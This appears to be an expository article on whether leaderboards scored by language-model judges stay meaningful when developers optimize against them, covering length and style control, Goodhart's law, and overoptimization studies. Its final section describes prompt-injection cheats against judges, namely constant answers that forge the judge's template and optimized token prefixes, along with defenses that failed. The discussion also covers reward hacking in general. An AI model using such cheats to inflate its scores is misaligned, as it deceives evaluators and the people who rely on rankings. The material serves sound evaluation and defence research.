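# Whether model-judged leaderboards can stay meaningful under optimization pressure

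## What a model-judged leaderboard measures

In machine learning, a leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI systems by their scores on a common test. If each question has one right answer, a short program can mark the responses. Many chatbot requests, such as writing a travel post, explaining interest rates, or planning a difficult conversation, have no single right answer. People can read and compare the responses, but that takes time and money, so since 2023 researchers have increasingly used another language model to do it. A model-judged leaderboard ranks systems by such a model's judgments. The judge is the language model together with its written instructions. An entrant is a system on the leaderboard, or the developer who put it there.

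A high rank attracts customers and attention, and developers can raise their rank in some ways that don't improve their models' answers. Whether the ranking stays meaningful once developers try to climb it depends on exactly what the score measures.

### One prompt through AlpacaEval 2.0

Researchers at Stanford released AlpacaEval in 2023 and its second version in January 2024. The test is a fixed, public list of 805 prompts. One of them is "How did US states get their names?", and AlpacaEval's documentation includes a sample record for that prompt.

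The entrant in this record is GPT-4. Its answer traces the names to Native American languages, European languages and historical figures, and gives the example of Alabama, which it says comes from a Choctaw word for plant gatherers. Every entrant is compared with a stored answer from the same reference model, here the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. The reference answer has similar content under bold headings and translates Alabama as "thicket clearers".

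A script then pastes the prompt and both answers into a template, reprinted in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025). The script labels the answers "m" and "M", in random order, and the judge must pick the one that is best "from a human perspective". The settings in EvalScope's *AlpacaEval2.0* guide show that the default judge is also the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo, so the judge and the reference on this board are the same model.

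For this record, the operators used a version of the judge that explains its choice before stating it. It picked the reference answer, citing the bold headings, the wider range of examples and some additional categories. It called GPT-4's answer accurate but less comprehensive. The explanation doesn't mention the two translations of Alabama.

So the entrant gets 0 for this prompt. The default judge skips the explanation and returns a single token, m or M, and the software reads off the probability behind that choice, which means that a narrow loss might count as 0.4 instead of 0. The win rate is the average over the whole list:

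win rate = 100 × average over 805 prompts of P(judge prefers the entrant's answer to the reference answer)

An entrant that reproduced the reference answers word for word would score 50.

The entrant's text goes straight into the judge's input, which a dishonest entrant can exploit. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports high win rates for "null models", which return the same text whatever the prompt. Honest developers also had considerable freedom, because Tatsu Lab, the Stanford group behind AlpacaEval, asked them on its *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* page to generate the answers, run the judge themselves and send in the results. Any developer could see the score before deciding whether to submit.

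### Two other designs

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 handwritten questions, each with a follow-up. For example, the model has to write a blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used software to choose the prompts for Arena-Hard-Auto. They sorted 200,000 prompts from real users into about 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo rate every prompt for qualities such as specificity and domain knowledge. Then they drew two prompts from each of 250 highly rated topics. Their judge works out its own solution before comparing the answers, and it compares each pair twice, once in each order, because the order can change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare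 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, its verdicts were consistent only 65% of the time.

| | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 | 500 | 80, each with a follow-up |
| What the judge returns | Probability that one answer is better | Preference on a five-point scale | Better answer or tie, or a score for one answer |
| Reference model | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 (March 2023) | None needed for single scores |
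| Cost per entrant | Under $10 | About $20 | About $10 |

### Length control and style control

Model judges tend to favor long answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list, and inserted the new version before the original, which made the answer longer without adding information. As judges, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time.

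Length control tries to take this out of the score. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would have been had both answers been equally long. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(judge prefers the entrant's answer) = logistic( θ + φ · tanh(d / s) + ψ · γ )

Here θ is the entrant's general strength against the reference, d is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of d, used to put the difference on a common scale. The last term adjusts for the prompt, where γ is the prompt's difficulty for the reference model and ψ is the weight of that difficulty for this entrant. The tanh function flattens out, so making a long answer even longer adds little. After fitting the coefficients, Dubois and colleagues set the middle term, which captures length, to zero and averaged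 the resulting probabilities over the prompts.

Telling GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or to give as much detail as possible had moved its raw win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%. The length correction narrowed that range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Other entrants kept some of the advantage. Claude 2.1, for example, still rose from 25.3% to 30.3% when told to be detailed. The correction also introduced a loophole. When Dubois and colleagues cut all but the strongest of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, the regression attributed the losses to length, which raised the win rate from a raw 3.7% to a corrected 25.9%. A penalty on the length coefficient reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

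Style control, which Li and colleagues applied to Arena-Hard-Auto, extends the idea to formatting. Their scores come from a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a strength such that the difference between two strengths predicts how often one beats the other. They added four features of the answers to this model: length, and the density of headers, bold text and lists. Without the correction, telling Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write in more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. With it, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the plain one 41.7. Li and colleagues conclude that manipulating length or formatting no longer helps, and the experiment supports this for the features they tested. But the correction removes only the effects of features someone has added to the model, so it would not account for a confident tone or flattery of the person asking.

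### Why such leaderboards spread

The first reason is that model judges are cheaper and faster than people. For AlpacaEval, a thousand comparisons by crowd workers cost $300 and took about ten hours, while a GPT-4 judge needed less than $14 and 24 minutes. Version 2.0 runs through its full list of instructions in under three minutes. Developers can afford to use it after every training run. AlpacaEval's documentation recommends this use but warns against relying on the benchmark for decisions such as whether to release a model.

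The judges also seemed good enough, though their rates of agreement with people are less impressive than they look. GPT-4 matched the majority verdict of AlpacaEval's human raters 69.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single human rater, but a rule that always picks the longer answer reached 62.2% on the same data. Zheng and colleagues, using different prompts and raters, found agreement above 80%, about the level at which people agreed with each other.

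Most people accepted model-judged leaderboards because their rankings closely matched the one from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous systems and vote for the better answer before learning which systems they are. Dubois and colleagues compared the Arena ranking with length-controlled AlpacaEval on 38 systems and found a Spearman correlation of 0.98 (1 would mean identical order), up from 0.94 before length control. Li and colleagues reported 0.93 for Arena-Hard-Auto, and 0.99 when they applied style control to both the judge's verdicts and the human votes.

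This kind of correlation depends heavily on which systems are included. On the 20 leading systems that Li and colleagues used, AlpacaEval's correlation was 0.92, not 0.98. Systems are easier to rank when they range from the best commercial models to small experimental ones. A high correlation also does not mean that a leaderboard can distinguish between systems of similar quality. MT-Bench reached 0.90 on the same 20 systems, yet its confidence intervals separated only 22.6% of the pairs, compared with 87.4% for Arena-Hard-Auto. The votes are themselves a proxy for quality. Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena a "silver standard" because internet users may respond to surface features more than to factual accuracy.

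A more serious limit for the question of optimization is that these correlations came mostly from general-purpose releases by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, whose developers had little reason to tune them for a GPT-4 judge. Dubois and colleagues point out that a cue like length can predict human preference at first and stop doing so once developers optimize against the metric. Their table has what looks like an early case. In March 2024 an entrant built on a Mistral model, which according to its name kept the best of 16 attempts, had a raw win rate of 34.9%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%. Controlling for length lowered the entrant's rate to 30.0% and raised that of Claude 3 Opus to 40.4%. The reported correlations show that the judges could rank systems that weren't tuned for them, but are poor evidence of how well they rank systems that are.

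### Model judges in late 2026

AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench are now of historical interest. AlpacaEval's list of major updates ends in March 2024, and OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, is still the top model in the data on Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page. Model judging has continued and is now used on harder tasks.

One current example is GDPval-AA, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, in which AI agents carry out 220 office tasks and submit files. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a "judge panel" that compares submissions in pairs, with the results converted into Elo ratings like those used in chess. According to *GDPval-AA v2*, a wiki article on systems-analysis.ru, three frontier models that take turns judging replaced the previous single model judge in June 2026.

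Other benchmarks use a rubric, a written list of things a good answer must do. For GDP.pdf, a test of reading long professional documents, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports the share of tasks on which an answer meets every criterion experts wrote for that task. Either people or models can apply a rubric, and K-Bench 01 uses models. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran nine systems on 178 requests that scientists and other users had sent to a commercial research agent. Three language models scored every run on eight dimensions without knowing which system had produced it.

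Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) shows that Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, still builds its main rankings on human votes. Models play a smaller role. Arena's *AutoEval scores* give a newly released system a provisional place within an hour, using a reward model trained on millions of past votes to predict which answer people will prefer. The score is labeled "AutoEval" until enough people have voted. A separate board, Agent Arena, ranks agents mostly by how their users react, using signals such as the count of praise against complaints. Since October 2026, a language model has decided one of its other signals, whether a command the agent ran failed through the agent's own mistake.

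### Three strengths of "meaningful"

Each of these leaderboards should measure target quality, usually how good informed people would find the answers. Judge error is the systematic difference between the judge's score and target quality. How much judge error is acceptable depends on how much a reader wants to conclude from the leaderboard.

By the strictest definition, a leaderboard is meaningful if its score equals target quality, so that a 60 means the same thing for every system. Few leaderboards could meet this standard even without gaming. GPT-4 had a win rate of 95.3% on the first AlpacaEval and a raw 23.6% on the second, because the operators had changed the reference model and the judge. In K-Bench, a score of 8 stands for work that a scientist would accept with minor edits, and zero, one or two systems reach it depending on which of the three judges does the scoring.

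A leaderboard can also be read more modestly, as only a ranking of entrants. Brueckner and colleagues found that their three judges broadly agreed on the order but not on first place. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average, while two of the judges put Claude Opus 5 first. The order of similarly strong systems can also depend on which reference model they are compared with. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo contradicted itself when judging three systems on between 4% and 8.5% of AlpacaEval's prompts, for example by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. This happened most among systems of similar strength.

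The evidence is better for the weakest reading, that large gaps are real even if small ones are noise. In tests on more than 40 new systems, Arena found that AutoEval picked the same winner as human voters over 90% of the time when the true gap exceeded 10 points, and every time when it exceeded 15. Below 5 points, the human votes could not separate the systems either. Presumably hardly anyone was tuning for an AutoEval score yet, so this result has the same limit as the older correlations. The weakest reading is enough for someone drawing up a shortlist, but a company that advertises first place needs the order to be right.

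### Two kinds of overfitting and three sources of pressure

Optimization pressure is any process that selects or changes entrants because of their score. It can spoil the score in two ways, which have different remedies.

Suppose an entrant's win rate rises by ten points. The operator writes new prompts of the same kind and runs the same judge on the entrant's answers. If the gain disappears, the entrant had overfitted to the old prompts, perhaps because they were in its training data. If the gain remains, the operator can give the new answers to a sound independent assessor, such as a group of careful human readers. If the gain disappears only then, the entrant has overfitted to the judge by learning an exploit, a pattern that the judge rewards although it does not improve the answers.

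Padding is the clearest example, since an instruction to write at length doesn't depend on the prompt and should raise the raw score on any list of prompts. Arena-Hard's second version has 500 new hard prompts, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*. New prompts help against memorized questions, but not by themselves against padded answers.

The crudest form of optimization pressure on a model-judged leaderboard is cheating, where an entrant submits text that manipulates the judge instead of answering the prompt. Developers can also train a system on the judge's verdicts, or on those of a model with similar preferences. This requires no bad intent, because a judge that tracks human preference seems like a reasonable source of training signal, and a developer may not notice when the system starts to learn the judge's errors.

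Choosing among variants can cause both kinds of overfitting, even without training on the score. For example, a developer might score twenty versions of a system and submit the highest-scoring one. Part of its lead may be real, but part is luck with those particular prompts, and part may come from a writing style that the judge scores higher.

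## Estimating how far optimization will distort a fixed public judge

When a developer submits the best of twenty versions, the operator can roughly estimate how much of that version's lead comes from luck or style. The objection that this is pointless, because entrants will eventually overfit any judge that is public and never changes, combines near-certainties with guesses about how entrants behave.

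### The case that overfitting is inevitable

The argument is that the judge makes systematic errors that entrants can find by querying it. Entrants benefit from a higher rank, so they have a reason to exploit these errors. Because the judge stays the same, an error can be exploited repeatedly once someone has found it. Entrants therefore accumulate exploits, and the score drifts away from target quality.

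The judge almost certainly makes errors. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, favors long answers. Newer judges make errors too. The three judges in K-Bench disagreed about how many systems had reached a score of 8, so at least one was wrong. The judge is fixed by definition here, though an operator can choose to change it.

Whether entrants can find the judge's errors depends on the leaderboard. Anyone with ten dollars could run AlpacaEval's judge and see its verdict on every prompt, while a board that scores each entrant once and publishes only the total reveals much less. A high rank can also be worth a lot to a company selling a model and almost nothing to a university group. The argument also rests on an unstated assumption that exploiting the judge takes less effort than improving the answers, which may not hold while real improvements are easy to find.

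*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the task better, is a "structural inevitability" whenever the evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the true objective. The idea comes from economics. Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1991 that people with several tasks shift their effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy. If a leaderboard's judge responds to headings but can't check facts, developers would put more work into headings. The paper predicts that the problem will grow without bound for AI agents, because each new tool multiplies the ways in which work can be good or bad, while the evaluation grows at best in proportion to the number of tools. This argument gives the direction in which effort will move, but not a way to estimate how many points of a given win rate are false.

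*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two 2022 theorems by Skalse and colleagues about "unhackable" proxies. A proxy is unhackable if no change to a system raises the proxy while lowering the true goal. If developers can adjust a system freely in every direction, an unhackable proxy must either score all systems the same or rank them exactly as the true goal does. If there are only finitely many systems to compare, an unhackable proxy that does neither nearly always exists.

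A leaderboard has finitely many entrants, but a developer tuning a model can choose from an almost continuous range of systems, so the finite theorem offers limited reassurance. It also guarantees only that some such proxy exists, and nobody has reason to think that GPT-4 Turbo with a particular template is one. More importantly, both theorems ignore the size of the distortion, so a judge that entrants can mislead by a tenth of a point is hackable in the same sense as one they can mislead by forty points.

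### Splitting the score into three parts

To get at the size, write the score as a sum:

score = target quality + judge error + sampling noise

Target quality, judge error and sampling noise are all expressed in points of win rate. Target quality and judge error are defined over an unlimited supply of prompts of this kind. Sampling noise is whatever depends on the particular prompts on the list, including odd verdicts that would average out over a longer list.

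Overfitting to the prompts inflates the sampling noise, and overfitting to the judge inflates the judge error.

### What luck adds

Take an entrant that wins half its comparisons on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. If each verdict is a plain win or loss, the standard error of the win rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 805) ≈ 0.018, or about 1.8 points.

AlpacaEval's judge returns probabilities, which vary less than wins and losses, so the true figure is somewhat smaller.

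*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 27 Meta variants on the human-voted Chatbot Arena before the release of Llama 4. If a developer has 27 equally good variants whose scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest score will be on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. The developer therefore gains about 3.5 points by choosing the top scorer.

However, variants of one model are not independent. They give similar answers, so they tend to get lucky on the same prompts, and shared luck doesn't help one variant beat the rest. If their scores correlate at 0.9, only a tenth of the variance separates them, so the gain is multiplied by √0.1 and falls to about 1.1 points.

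| Equally good variants tried | Expected gain, independent scores | Expected gain, scores correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 27 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.7 | 1.8 |

High correlations are realistic. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found that image classifiers agreed with each other far more than their accuracy alone would explain, and proved that such similarity reduces overfitting. The gain from luck also grows slowly with the number of attempts. Going from 27 variants to 1,000 adds only about two points, even when the scores are independent.

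These figures assume that the developer finishes all the variants, scores them once and stops. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) points to the more dangerous case, in which the experimenter sees how earlier models did before designing the next one. As an extreme example of using feedback, suppose a system can write two equally good answers to every prompt, each with an independent 50% chance of beating the reference. A developer who runs the judge on both sets and keeps the winner for each prompt can expect a win rate of 75%, because both answers lose only a quarter of the time. None of that 25-point gain from two runs would carry over to new prompts. Submitting hand-picked answers would be cheating, but developers ordinarily use the same feedback when they rewrite a system's instructions after reading the prompts it lost.

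### What judge error adds

Luck on the prompts shrinks as the list gets longer, but judge error doesn't. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for the simplest case, where quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution. Applied to a choice among variants, it is:

real share of the selected gain = Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(judge error))

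If quality and judge error vary equally among the variants, half of the gain is real. For example, if both have a standard deviation of 2 points, and we ignore sampling noise for now, the highest-scoring of 27 variants will score about 5.7 points above the average one. About 2.8 of those points will come from better answers and the other 2.8 from judge error.

If we add back the noise of an 805-prompt list and treat it as independent between variants, the winner's lead grows to about 6.7 points, of which 2.4 are quality, 2.4 are judge error and 1.9 are luck. An operator who reruns the contest on fresh prompts will see the lead fall to 4.8 and may take all of that for quality, though half of it is judge error. Using a hundred times as many prompts would nearly eliminate the luck, but judge error would still make up half of the remaining lead.

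In this model, the real share of a selected gain also equals the square of the correlation between score and quality. A correlation of 0.98, the figure for length-controlled AlpacaEval against Chatbot Arena, would make 96% of the gain real. But that correlation was measured across 38 very different systems. A developer chooses among variants of a single model, which may be nearly equal in quality but differ considerably in length, tone and layout. Across those variants, the judge's errors could easily vary more than quality does.

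*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a related drop. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with the dataset's reference scores. The correlation was 0.47 across all answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because much of the overall agreement was about which prompts tended to have good answers. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

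Part of this loss came from coarse scoring, since GPT-5 used only about 20 different values and often gave several answers the same score. When it compared answers in pairs, as AlpacaEval's judge does, the figure rose from 21% to 61% on a matched set of pairs, some of them deliberately easy. Landesberg also notes that overall correlations can still be adequate for comparing whole models over many prompts. The result matters for leaderboards because developers pick from close alternatives, and a judge's agreement with a reference can drop sharply when the comparison is restricted to those.

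### Goodhart's law

Economists and computer scientists call this Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her wording is too strong for leaderboards, since selecting on the score still raised quality by 2.8 points in the example above.

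*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms that go by this name. The formula describes one of them, regressional Goodhart. Selecting for a high score means selecting partly for quality and partly for whatever else raises the score, so the winner is usually worse than its score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest is seldom the best. Manheim and Garrabrant write that this effect "cannot be avoided" with an inexact measure. It is also fairly harmless, because more selection still brings more quality, and an operator who knows the variances can discount the winner's lead.

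Extremal Goodhart is worse because selection pushes entrants into a region where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. When typical answers run from one paragraph to four, longer ones may well be better because they cover more. A judge that has learned this pattern will still reward length at twenty paragraphs, even though readers have given up by then. Data from ordinary entrants can't reveal the problem, since none of them wrote answers that long.

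Manheim and Garrabrant's other two categories are causal Goodhart, where changing the measured feature doesn't affect the goal, and adversarial Goodhart, where someone with different aims manipulates the measure. An example of causal Goodhart is a developer adding headings because good answers tend to have them.

#### Why the rare large errors matter most

How far optimization distorts a fixed judge depends mainly on how often the judge makes very large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy. If the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, the measure loses its value only very slowly as selection becomes stricter. With a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal, the paper's approximation implies that the measure stays useful until someone selects roughly the top one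 in 50 billion.

If the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, the same correlation gives far less protection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb in that case is to select no more narrowly than the top 14%. Beyond some point, further selection is useless, which they call weak Goodhart, or harmful, which they call strong Goodhart.

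*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a similar result for selection above a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of what passes falls back to the average of the whole population as the threshold rises. This happens because an extremely high score is more likely to come from one enormous error than from extremely good answers. If the error is independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of what passes rises without bound.

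A win rate can't exceed 100%, so its errors can't have a true heavy tail, but a few large exploits can have the same effect over the range that matters. Suppose quality varies among variants with a standard deviation of 2 points, the judge is otherwise accurate, and one variant in a hundred has an exploit that adds 30 points to its score. Choosing the highest-scoring of 27 variants then raises real quality by about 3 points on average, while choosing from 100 raises it by only about 2. The larger search is more likely to include a variant with an exploit, which wins whatever its quality.

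Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, the kind of model that Arena uses for AutoEval. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, and a search for token sequences with very high scores found only modest ones. These results are mildly encouraging about real errors, but the two models were small, and a language model that reads instructions can be attacked in other ways. On AlpacaEval, null models achieved high win rates, which are errors about as large as the scale permits.

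The proofs that light tails are safe also assume that error and quality are independent, an assumption Kwa and colleagues themselves doubt. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops this assumption and concludes that dependence doesn't change the kind of effect as long as both tails are light. Knowing whether any large exploit exists is therefore more useful to an operator than knowing the judge's average error precisely.

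### The overoptimization curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues produced the best-known measurements of this process. Because human ratings were too expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. Then they optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

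They did the optimizing in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher. To measure how far the optimized system had moved from the original, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two systems give to the same outputs. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed

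best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where R is the improvement over the starting point. The coefficient α reflects how quickly optimization pays off at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors eat into the gain. Under the best-of-n formula, real quality peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. The proxy score, meanwhile, goes on rising. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it at 60,000, where it held.

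Regressional Goodhart alone can't produce this curve, because under the simple formula quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, as optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and proxies trained on more data also led to better gold scores, so a better judge can withstand more optimization. A larger language model gained less from optimization but did not exploit the proxy more. Gao and colleagues also calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, training a new proxy with fresh data k times during reinforcement learning would raise the final gold score by β d log k. Replacing the judge therefore helps, but each further replacement adds less.

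These experiments are now four years old, and their numbers do not transfer to current leaderboards. The language models were versions of GPT-3, the proxies were tiny by today's standards, and the gold standard was another model with its own errors. Best-of-n there meant choosing among answers to one prompt rather than among whole systems. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones. The general shape of the curves has lasted, with moderate optimization against an imperfect judge improving the answers and a great deal of it making them worse.

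### Why ImageNet and Kaggle held up

By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same public test images for almost a decade. If repeated use always ruined a fixed test, these older benchmarks should have been worthless by then. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

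Accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into categories, fell by 11 to 14 points. At first sight that looks like massive overfitting. But the order of the models hardly changed, and newer models had not lost more than older ones:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each point of accuracy gained on the old images came with a gain of 1.1 points on the new ones. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, later gains should have been partly illusory and this slope should have been below 1. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Choosing images that a larger share of the human labelers had recognized moved average accuracy by 14 points. Recht and colleagues couldn't rule out that tuning had caused about the same drop in accuracy for every model, but that would leave the ranking intact.

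*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) provides a cleaner test, using 120 machine learning competitions on Kaggle. Kaggle shows participants their score on one part of the test data and picks the winners by their score on another part, which it keeps private until the end. The split is normally random, so the two parts should be equally hard. Public and private scores matched closely, even where participants made as many as 35,000 submissions. Among the top entries, the gap was usually below one percentage point of accuracy. The five accuracy competitions with large gaps had tiny test sets, data from only seven people, or a split that wasn't random.

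*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) notes that the finding surprised people in the field. Recht and colleagues suggest two explanations. Researchers may in effect follow something like the Ladder algorithm, which limits what entrants learn from each submission, or the models people build may be too alike to exploit the quirks of a test set. A more recent study of automated tuning, *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), found no overfitting of this kind in about 60% of runs, but it did occur in the other roughly 40%.

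This is reassuring about overfitting to the prompts, but AlpacaEval has only 805 of them, well below the minimum of about 10,000 test examples that Roelofs and colleagues suggest.

The ImageNet and Kaggle studies tested only whether years of competition had inflated the sampling noise, so their good news doesn't extend to overfitting to the judge. ImageNet and Kaggle mark each answer against a stored label, and they mark new or private examples the same way as public ones. Some labels are wrong, but a classifier can only output a category, and a wrong category earns no credit however confident the classifier is. The judge-error term was therefore close to zero from the start.

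A similar replication on AlpacaEval, with new prompts and the same judge, would pass an entrant that had climbed by padding its answers.

Kaggle also helps to test the argument that distortion is inevitable. Its public test data stayed fixed during a competition, participants could query it repeatedly, and some competitions paid prize money. Those conditions produced very little distortion. A model-judged leaderboard adds a judge with systematic preferences and entrants that can write anything they like, and this combination makes that argument plausible there.

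### A matter of degree

The claim that any fixed public judge will be overfit is almost trivially true if a distortion of a tenth of a point counts. Whether overfitting will make the ranking useless depends on how similar the variants are, how much the judge's errors vary among them compared with how much their quality varies, and whether a large exploit exists. These factors differ between leaderboards, and an operator can partly measure them.

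An operator can also change some of these quantities without changing the judge. On AlpacaEval, length control removed about three quarters of the difference in win rate between GPT-4 Turbo's concise and detailed answers.

The estimates also affect how to read a gap on the leaderboard. A 2-point lead could come entirely from picking the luckiest of ten unrelated variants. A 15-point lead can't come from picking the luckiest of any plausible number of finished variants, but it could come from a single exploit, which can add more than 15 points. Operators therefore most need to rule out judge error when a lead is very large.

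## Testing the judge against deliberate cheating

The cheapest way to look for a large exploit is to submit an entry that deserves no credit and see how the judge scores it. The leaderboard's operator knows the correct score in advance, so the test needs no human raters and costs no more than scoring an ordinary entry.

Benchmarks can fail this test even when nobody is trying to cheat. In τ-bench, AI agents handle customer requests for an airline and a retailer, and a program scores them mainly by checking whether the company's database ends up in the right state. If a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail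 tasks.

A model judge can at least detect a missing answer. But its input includes whatever the entrant wrote, which gives a cheater more ways to manipulate the score.

### The null model

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, researchers at Sea AI Lab and Singapore Management University tested AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench with null models, which give the same answer to every prompt. All three benchmarks used the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

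The first attempts to cheat used persuasion. ChatGPT wrote dozens of answers that didn't address the prompt but contained self-praise, such as claims to be accurate, relevant and complete. AlpacaEval's judge gave these answers win rates below 1%. An answer containing only an instruction to pick it scored 0.0%.

The cheat that worked was a constant answer that imitated the judge's template. The judge receives the filled-in template as one long text. Because the answer copied the template's layout, the judge treated part of the answer as the operator's text and evaluated an invented comparison instead of the real one. The cheat worked whichever answer came first.

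The researchers wrote this answer by hand, and it already beat every verified entrant on AlpacaEval. They then added a prefix of mostly meaningless tokens, which they found by repeatedly changing a token, querying the judge, and keeping the change if it made a win more likely. For AlpacaEval, this took 384 rounds on ten practice prompts.

| | Best verified entrant, before October 2024 | Handwritten constant answer | With optimized prefix |
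|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 57.5% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 51.3% | 59.5% | 76.9% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 82.6% | 67.2% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 8.96 | 7.75 | 9.55 |

Length control raised the null model's win rate by almost ten points because its constant answer was short. Dubois and colleagues had found this loophole.

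Hiding the test prompts would not have stopped this cheat. The researchers assumed that the prompts were secret and developed the prefix on a different, public dataset. With two of Meta's Llama 3 models as judges, access to the real prompts raised the length-controlled win rate from 95.4% to 99.8% for the smaller model and from 95.1% to 99.4% for the larger one. Access added so little because the cheat exploits the template, which is the same for every prompt.

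The handwritten answer alone worked best against the strongest judge, reaching 76.8% with GPT-4 Turbo but only 13.5% with the older GPT-3.5 and under 3% with either Llama model. The researchers suggest that the stronger judge was better at following instructions, including forged ones. The weaker judges could also be exploited, and a prefix search against the Llama models pushed both above 95%.

The finished cheats did not transfer well between judges. The version that scored 86.5% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge scored 0.4% with GPT-3.5. An operator therefore learns very little from seeing a published cheat fail against a different judge. The useful test is to search for a new cheat against the judge that the leaderboard uses.

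### Defenses that failed and one that hurt honest entrants

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* tests four defenses. The first is to keep the judge's template secret and publish only paraphrased versions. The researchers optimized a cheat on four paraphrases and then ran it on the real template, with the smaller Llama model as judge. The cheat still had a length-controlled win rate of 92.1%, about three points lower than when they knew the template. A template with a completely different structure might have been a better defense, but they did not test one.

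The second defense was a perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability. The researchers set the threshold at the highest perplexity in GPT-4 Turbo's answers so that it wouldn't reject honest entrants. The handwritten cheat passed the filter, and its win rate stayed at 76.8%.

For the third, they added a sentence to the template telling the judge to prioritize the first instruction. The length-controlled win rate fell from 76.8% to 62.5%, which would still have put the null model ahead of the best verified entrant.

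The last defense, SmoothLLM, randomly alters some of the text before the judge reads it. Inserting or swapping characters at a rate of 20% cut the cheat's score to almost zero. But a rate of just 1.25% also cut the score of GPT-4o's honest answers to almost zero, presumably because they looked garbled next to the reference answers. An operator should therefore test every new defense on honest entrants before adopting it.

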